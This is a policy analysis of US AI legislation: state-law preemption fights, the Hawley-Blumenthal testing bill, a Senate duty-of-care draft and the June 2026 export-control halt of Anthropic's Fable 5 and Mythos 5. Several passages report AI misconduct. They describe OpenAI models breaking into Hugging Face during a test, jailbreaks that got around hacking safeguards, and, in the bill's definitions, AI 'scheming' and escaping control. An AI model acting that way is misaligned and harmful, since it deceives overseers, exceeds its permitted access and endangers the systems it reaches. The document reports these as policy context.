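Trump revived the idea in November 2025. He wrote on social media that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race," and suggested putting one in the annual defense bill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the effort. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Supporters were beginning to offer something in exchange, since some of the proposals would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

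Lawmakers on the defense committees of both chambers resisted adding preemption to the defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, and the provision was dropped without a floor vote. Hawley wrote "Good," according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. The provision failed to get into a must-pass bill even though the president and Republican congressional leaders supported it. Supporters of a testing mandate would have to persuade similar negotiators with less help from the White House.

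Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot override state laws by decree, so the order relies on lawsuits and on withholding federal money. It directs the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to make the states that have them ineligible for some of their broadband money. It also directs two federal regulators to look for grounds on which existing federal law might override state rules, and two of Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill. The bill was not supposed to override state laws on child safety, most rules for data centers, or states' own use of AI.

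Much of this went slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list and both regulators' work had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission, one of the regulators, asked for comments on a statement that federal law can implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

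States sometimes backed down before a court had ruled. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while facing suits from xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 percent of the vote.

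### The White House framework

In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), Thierer summed up the main objection to the moratorium as "you can't preempt something with nothing." The White House answered on March 20 with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations for Congress that includes protecting children on AI services, fighting AI-enabled scams and limiting unauthorized digital copies of people.

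It offers much less on frontier models. The White House asks Congress to make sure national security agencies understand what these models can do and have plans for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It does not ask for mandatory tests or audits, and opposes any new federal body to write AI rules. States would keep their general consumer protection laws and their zoning powers, but could no longer regulate AI development or penalize developers when someone else uses a model illegally. They would therefore lose their power over frontier safety without any federal agency clearly gaining it.

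Two days earlier, Blackburn had published her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. Alston & Bird, a law firm, finds that it generally reflects the same priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability. In 2025, therefore, she seems to have opposed the terms of that ban more than the idea of a national standard. House Republican leaders also considered adding preemption to a package of children's online safety bills in the hope of attracting Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

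### What the state frontier laws require

A ban on state regulation of AI development would override a small group of laws, mainly California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. As of early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 but the governor had not yet signed it. FPF finds that the three measures are similar. All use the same compute threshold and place their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

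Those large developers must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. It explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to reduce that risk, and how they protect the model's weights from theft. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and the risks they assessed.

The laws differ more in their reporting deadlines and penalties. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois generally allow 72 hours. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, while the other two states can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, and Illinois requires outside audits.

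None of these duties involves a government test or lets a state block a model's release. Preemption would therefore remove disclosure rules and one state's audits. If a federal replacement had weaker disclosure rules and no testing requirement, the public would know less about frontier models.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, released the broad draft that they later split up. It would apply much of the state framework nationwide and add a stronger audit rule. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would need an audit every six months from a licensed independent verification organization. The FRONTIER Act later kept this requirement for only the very largest developers. Under the draft, violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also write CAISI into law and give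 it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people and companies use AI, for instance in hiring, housing or health care. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. California would also lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

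Trahan explained this choice in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She would accept preemption only alongside a strong federal standard, since without one it "is a moratorium." She called the states' power over deployment and use her "red line." The time limit was meant to force Congress to return to the subject. If the bill passed in 2026, preemption would end in December 2029. The audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years, so if Congress failed to act, states could enforce their laws again but the federal protections would be gone.

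The line between development and use is also hard to draw. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to children would probably survive. But FPF thinks the same law might count as regulating development if it required a company to train its chatbot differently. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Trahan answered that the draft explicitly preserved privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws, and state rules for anything that happens once a model is released.

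BSA (2026), the software industry's trade group, called the draft "credible and substantive," and the Information Technology Industry Council also supported it. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado (2026) welcomed the combination of outside audits and a single federal standard but warned that the details still mattered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some industry groups opposed the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

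The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized the preemption clause. Workers and consumers would gain little from frontier audits if they lost existing state protections. The draft left most rules on AI use in place, so this objection is strongest where a state law covers both development and use. Safety groups disagreed about the bill's substance but not about preemption. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify overriding the states.

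The House Democrats' own AI group, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, rejected the draft the day it appeared. The commission's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) said that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for dialogue. Ted Lieu of California, a co-chair of the commission, had led an earlier bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. Trahan had brought two Democrats with her, but neither was involved in preparing the party's AI agenda.

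### Would fifty sets of rules help China?

Supporters of preemption argue that state laws slow American companies down and so help Chinese ones catch up. In 2025, Republicans cited competition with China to argue both for and against preemption. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation said that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so."

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate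 does not measure what a frontier developer spends on compliance or how much state laws delay a model.

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most companies that use AI may face a confusing mix of rules. At a panel on December 1, 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it. He also warned that compliance would be especially costly for small businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

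But these are mostly rules about products and their use, which the June draft would have left to the states. Only three states had laws on the development of frontier models in June, and those laws were similar. A company can reuse most of one safety plan in all three states, and few small businesses can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Even a $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. The laws also let a developer publish its report on the day of release, so they need not shorten the American lead.

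The argument would be much stronger if states required tests before release. Suppose California and New York each required a 30-day test and refused to run the two tests at the same time. Northmere, the fictional developer, would have to wait 60 days before offering its model in both states. A single federal test would avoid that duplication. Congress therefore has a better reason to override state testing requirements than state disclosure rules, but the existing frontier laws mainly require disclosure.

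### A floor or a ceiling

A federal law can override state laws in part. If it sets a floor, states may add stricter rules, but if it sets a ceiling, they may not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the states' current floor "into a federal ceiling."

The deadlines for incident reports show the difference. Suppose Northmere discovers a safety incident on May 20, 2027, that puts nobody in immediate danger but must be reported under both New York and federal law. New York allows 72 hours, so its deadline is May 23. The June draft allowed 15 days, until June 4. Northmere would still have to report to New York by May 23 if the federal rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, New York could not enforce its deadline and Northmere could wait until June 4. In a state with no frontier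 law, the federal deadline would add protection either way.

It can be hard to tell which law is stricter. If the incident did threaten lives, the June draft would require a report within 24 hours, sooner than New York's general deadline. A law that set a floor would have to specify whether courts should compare each deadline separately or the two laws as a whole. A floor would also give companies less of the uniformity they want. Northmere might follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, but it would have to adjust whenever another state went further.

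EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that states would have less reason to add their own. Trahan has since moved toward a floor too, in a November outline for rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the successor to the draft's frontier rules. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the midterm elections, according to Lau and colleagues. More states may now pass strict AI laws, and that prospect makes a ceiling more valuable to the companies and harder for Democrats in Congress to accept.

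## The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: a federal test before release

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in the U.S. Congress on September 29, 2025. It would make developers hand their models to the government, which none of the state frontier laws does.

The bill would require the Energy Department to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The department runs the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, so it already employs people who can do classified testing. But the bill provides no new money for the work, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out.

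### What developers would owe

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the company behind it. It defines a developer to include anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, so a startup that heavily retrained a large open-weight model would have the same duties as the company that built it. Foreign companies are not exempt. A Chinese developer would have to take part in testing before offering a large enough model to Americans, though an American fine would do little to stop people from downloading the model from a server abroad.

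Developers must join the program and, on request, give the department their code, training data and weights, the software that runs the model, and details of how they designed and trained it. A company counts as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could ask about a model that the company never plans to sell.

The bill's fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. It would exceed New York's top fine on the fourth day. Over a year, the minimum comes to $365 million, or about 7 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

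The testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming" (deceiving the people who run the system). Testers would have to attack the model at least as skillfully as real criminals are likely to. They would probably find the weakness in the model from Northmere, the fictional developer whose refusals an attacker can defeat in an afternoon.

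Other parts of the definition are much harder to test. An incident can also be a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory can observe before people start using the model. Loss of control includes any case in which a system operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which, read literally, covers many ordinary software errors.

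In Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), Hawley promised that the bill would better inform "Congress and the American people." But the testing is classified and the bill does not require the department to publish results, so the public might learn very little.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The program must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. Those options include "potential nationalization." The program would end after seven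 years unless Congress renewed it. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the program would have to open by May 30, the first plan would be due on February 24, 2028, and testing would end in March 2034.

### Whether a model that fails can still be released

Because the bill sets no pass mark, a developer may release a model that does badly on the tests. The bill bans release only if the developer has not participated or has withheld material.

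In early coverage, Nextgov called the bill an "approval framework" and described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance." *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, made the narrower claim that developers would have to submit product information before deployment. Chemical Facility Security News agrees that the department would get no power to regulate developers, but calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. The required plan makes that growth plausible, though Congress would have to pass another law before the department could license anything.

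The bill is less clear about timing, because it does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for the tests. Suppose Northmere hands over its weights on April 3 and answers every request, but the testers are still working on May 3, its planned release date. If participating means cooperating, Northmere can release the model. If it means staying in the program until the tests are finished, the department could delay the release indefinitely just by being slow. The first reading fits the text better, since the program is supposed to "offer" testing and the ban depends on what the developer does. A cautious company might still wait rather than risk $1 million a day.

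The bill leaves a similar gap at the start because it sets no separate date for the ban. The ban would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, up to 90 days before companies had a program to join. If the president signed on March 1, Northmere might still be unable to comply on May 3. The department would probably not fine a company for that, but the sponsors could remove the doubt with a one-sentence amendment.

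The ban also does not cover a company's internal use of a model, because "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI did not know for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A ban on release could not have stopped this. The duty to participate might have helped, since it applies from the start of training, but only if the department had asked to examine the models in time.

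### Free speech and the power of agencies

A law that did require approval before release would face two main constitutional objections. The first is that it would be a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and that a judge must then rule promptly.

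This objection works only if releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which people once needed a government license to export. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, although the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in the journal *Lawfare* in 2024 that this reasoning does not extend to model weights in general, since people do not use those long lists of numbers to communicate.

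Legal scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what models produce. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that it protects much of this output, partly because users have their own rights to receive information and to speak with the help of a tool. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that the outputs are nobody's speech because no person chooses the particular words, and that the government therefore has more room to regulate them for safety.

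Even if some of a model's output is speech, courts may accept a rule aimed at what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network also targets function. A test of a model's effect on civil liberties could come closer to judging what the model tells people, so that part of the Hawley-Blumenthal definition is more open to legal challenge.

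S. 2938 as a whole is legally safer than a licensing law because it gives nobody the power to reject a model. Its weak point is that it sets no deadline for testing. If the department claimed the right to hold a model until its testers finished, the developer could argue that *Freedman* forbids such an open-ended wait. A review with a fixed deadline, like the NSA review in the American AI Security Act, is easier to defend on this point.

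The second objection is about delegation. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that leaves decisions to an agency must include an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is lenient. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for failing it since the 1930s, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it rejected such a challenge to a telephone and internet subsidy program by 6 votes to 3. S. 2938 would also require Congress to approve any new definition of the models covered, which keeps one of the most important choices with Congress.

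A related doctrine is more of an obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political significance. If the Energy Department read "participate" as allowing it to keep models that fail the test off the market, a developer could reply that Congress never clearly gave the department that power. If Congress wants to block dangerous models, it would therefore have to write that power into the statute, along with a standard for using it.

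### A populist Republican and a liberal Democrat

Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI since 2023, when Blumenthal chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology and Hawley was its senior Republican. At a subcommittee hearing that May, Altman told them he favored a new agency that would license the most capable models, though two years later he told Cruz that government approval would be "disastrous." In September 2023 the senators published an outline for an AI law that included licensing by an independent oversight body. S. 2938 is more modest. It would require testing first and leave licensing to the department's plan, so the sponsors can support it without agreeing yet on how strict the permanent rules should be.

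The bill also combines concerns from both parties. In the announcement, Hawley named national security, civil liberties and labor protections as interests that Congress should not sacrifice to AI. Both Democrats close to the unions and Republicans who distrust large technology companies can support that list.

Hawley's distrust of the companies is central to his case. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he argued that AI agents are products, and that a company that builds one recklessly should be responsible if the agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Several AI executives had just called for regulation, but Hawley objected that they also wanted an antitrust exemption and a part in writing the rules. His answer was "no, no, no." He said he did not know whether AI threatens human existence,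 so a senator can accept his argument without believing the more extreme warnings.

At the time, Hawley also announced a separate bill that would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. Testing would make such a law easier to enforce. If Northmere released the model unchanged after receiving a government report about the weakness, it would have trouble claiming later that it could not have known. But the tests would be classified, so a hospital suing Northmere might not be able to get the report.

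Hawley mostly answers the argument from competition with China indirectly. MeriTalk contrasts his focus on corporate responsibility with the position of other Republicans, who have largely stressed the need to stay competitive. He also takes the rivalry seriously, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off American trade and research with China in AI. Keeping American technology from China is compatible with his proposal to check what American companies sell at home.

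Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that when the senators introduced S. 2938, the White House was already warning that regulation could hurt American innovation and competition with China. The bill's text is a better answer to that warning than Hawley's speeches. The bill would not limit internal use or require developers to stop training, and if participating only means cooperating, it need not delay a release. The greater danger to the American lead is theft, because the bill has no rules for protecting the weights and training data that the department would collect.

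### A year without a vote

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists that referral as the latest action. Cruz, the committee's chairman, had recently released his own bill to loosen rules for AI companies. At a hearing soon afterwards, he said that "America is in an AI race with China," according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

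Safety groups welcomed the bill. In ARI's *Sen. Hawley introduces AI oversight legislation*, Carson praised it as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published an analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), that found only "a handful of small issues." But this support did not produce a hearing or a vote.

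The sponsors tried again after the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation." Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and wrote that Xi had promised to do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI." S. 2938 will expire with the current Congress unless it becomes law first.

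### The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz bill

Another Senate bill had more powerful sponsors. In September 2026, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The 2023 bill was S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The revised version had no published text as of September 14 (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), so its terms are known only from people involved in the talks.

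The 2023 bill relied on companies to check their own systems. For the most sensitive uses, such as running critical infrastructure, they would have certified that their systems met the Commerce Department's standards. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended.

The 2026 draft gives the government a larger role. Developers would have a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that they were meeting it and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Most of the proof would probably come from companies' own tests, and the government would test when the Secretary chose to. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate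 known major risks*, reported that the negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to override state laws on some of the same risks.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Energy Department | The company, and government auditors if the Secretary of Commerce sends them |
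| Is government testing automatic? | Every covered developer must take part | Not in the reported terms, though leading Democrats want it |
| Can the government block a model for being unsafe? | No | Yes, but the company can go to court |
| State AI laws | Unaffected | Overridden for certain severe risks |

The draft therefore has weaker testing provisions than S. 2938 but stronger provisions for blocking releases. It also raises the free speech problem more directly. *Freedman* requires the government to go to court to defend a ban, but under the reported terms the company may have to bring the case. The negotiators could avoid this by requiring the government to seek a court order before it blocks a release.

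One of the main disputes was over who should do the testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for mandatory testing at the national laboratories to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Her proposal is close to the Hawley-Blumenthal approach. Cruz described the purpose of testing more narrowly, as addressing catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

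Outside groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, pressed for more in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026). They asked for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The draft's preemption clause conflicts with the last demand.

Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, rejected the idea that such a law would help China. He told reporters that Congress could set guardrails for the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race." This was an important concession from a Republican leader, and it applied to a draft that included a power to block releases. People involved told Semafor that the bill was the only one with a real chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

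Cruz had canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up a bill until the lame-duck session after the election. The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

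After the election, Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A deal in the Senate would still have to get past Trump, who said in September that the government already had adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

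## Testing by executive order, and the June 2026 halt of Anthropic's models

Trump's claim that the government already has adequate powers rests partly on two steps his administration took in June 2026, neither of which needed a new law. On June 2 he ordered agencies to set up voluntary testing for frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline.

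### The June 2 order

On May 21 Trump called off a signing event for the order hours before it was due to begin, because he disliked the text and worried it could weaken the American lead over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Earlier drafts reportedly called for 90 days of government access to a new model. The version he signed calls for up to 30 days, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation.

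The testing part of the order deals only with hacking. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build the classified benchmark and set the threshold at which a model counts as "covered." A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered for that reason alone. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role. The order does not say which of these agencies will test the models developers submit.

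The 30 days come before the date the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners," which may be well before the public release. Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer, wants to give some hospitals early access on April 20, 2027, and release its model to everyone on May 3. To offer the full 30 days, it would have to give the government access by March 21. The government can also help choose the partners, but the order sets no criteria for the choice, as Mondaq points out.

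The order's clause against mandatory licensing, as published by the White House, states only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws and adds that the order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not use the clause to stop the Commerce Department from demanding a license under export law.

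### A framework the public has not seen

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies had commented on a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner examined it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

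Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. Attendees told Axios for an earlier article, *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the test more realistic, since examiners see the safeguards that customers will face, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem without missing its release date.

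The framework leaves out open-weight models and does nothing about Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An American model could therefore still be under review while an unreviewed Chinese competitor is already available. Smaller American developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

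There is little public reporting on which models have gone through the framework since August. The two best-documented cases of early access are from June, before the framework existed, and in both the government later restricted the model.

### How the administration halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal jailbreak," a method that gets around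 the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had gotten the new model to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Amodei then argued in several calls with officials that the method was narrow, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Accounts of what happened next conflict. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

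The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The Amazon report was evidently one reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports another, citing a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

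Anthropic's own tests suggest that the bypass revealed little. In most cases the model had only identified software flaws, and in one it had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

The company has an interest in this conclusion, but even if the conclusion is right, the government's worry may have been reasonable. Anthropic judged the danger by what the bypass had produced. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because they were not as capable as Mythos. On that view, even a narrow bypass is alarming, because someone might widen it and reach abilities that no other model has. With a written standard, Anthropic would have known before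 the launch which view the government would apply.

### An export rule used as an off switch

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export license. The department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that the department relied on for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

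The law firm Mayer Brown finds several weak points in this use of the law. Commerce had sought to control model weights before, but never a model itself. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The letter also covered foreign nationals everywhere, although the regulation concerns particular countries.

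These questions were also hard to bring to court, because the 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A challenger has to make a harder case, such as that the Commerce Department acted entirely outside its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on grounds that included a lack of statutory authority. The case was still pending when the department lifted the controls.

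Four House members, Democrats Liccardo and Lieu and Republicans Obernolte and Scott Franklin of Florida, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions, including whether Commerce had followed the public notice process in the 2018 law and whether it had tested all models against the same standard. The members also asked which criteria would lead the department to restore access and who would make that decision, because no public document gave the answers.

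### The terms of release

Commerce loosened the controls in two steps. In a letter dated June 26, it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to let its own foreign employees use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, became available to customers again on July 1.

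By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Commerce acted.

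As conditions of the release, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that, in his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. After the halt, Anthropic thus had continuing duties to the government that no statute or published rule imposes on its competitors.

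The controls lasted 18 days, shorter than the 30-day reviews that some bills would require, but they applied to a model that customers were already using. For the first two weeks, the letter also barred the company's foreign employees from using its best models, which may have slowed work on the next ones.

### OpenAI's limited launch

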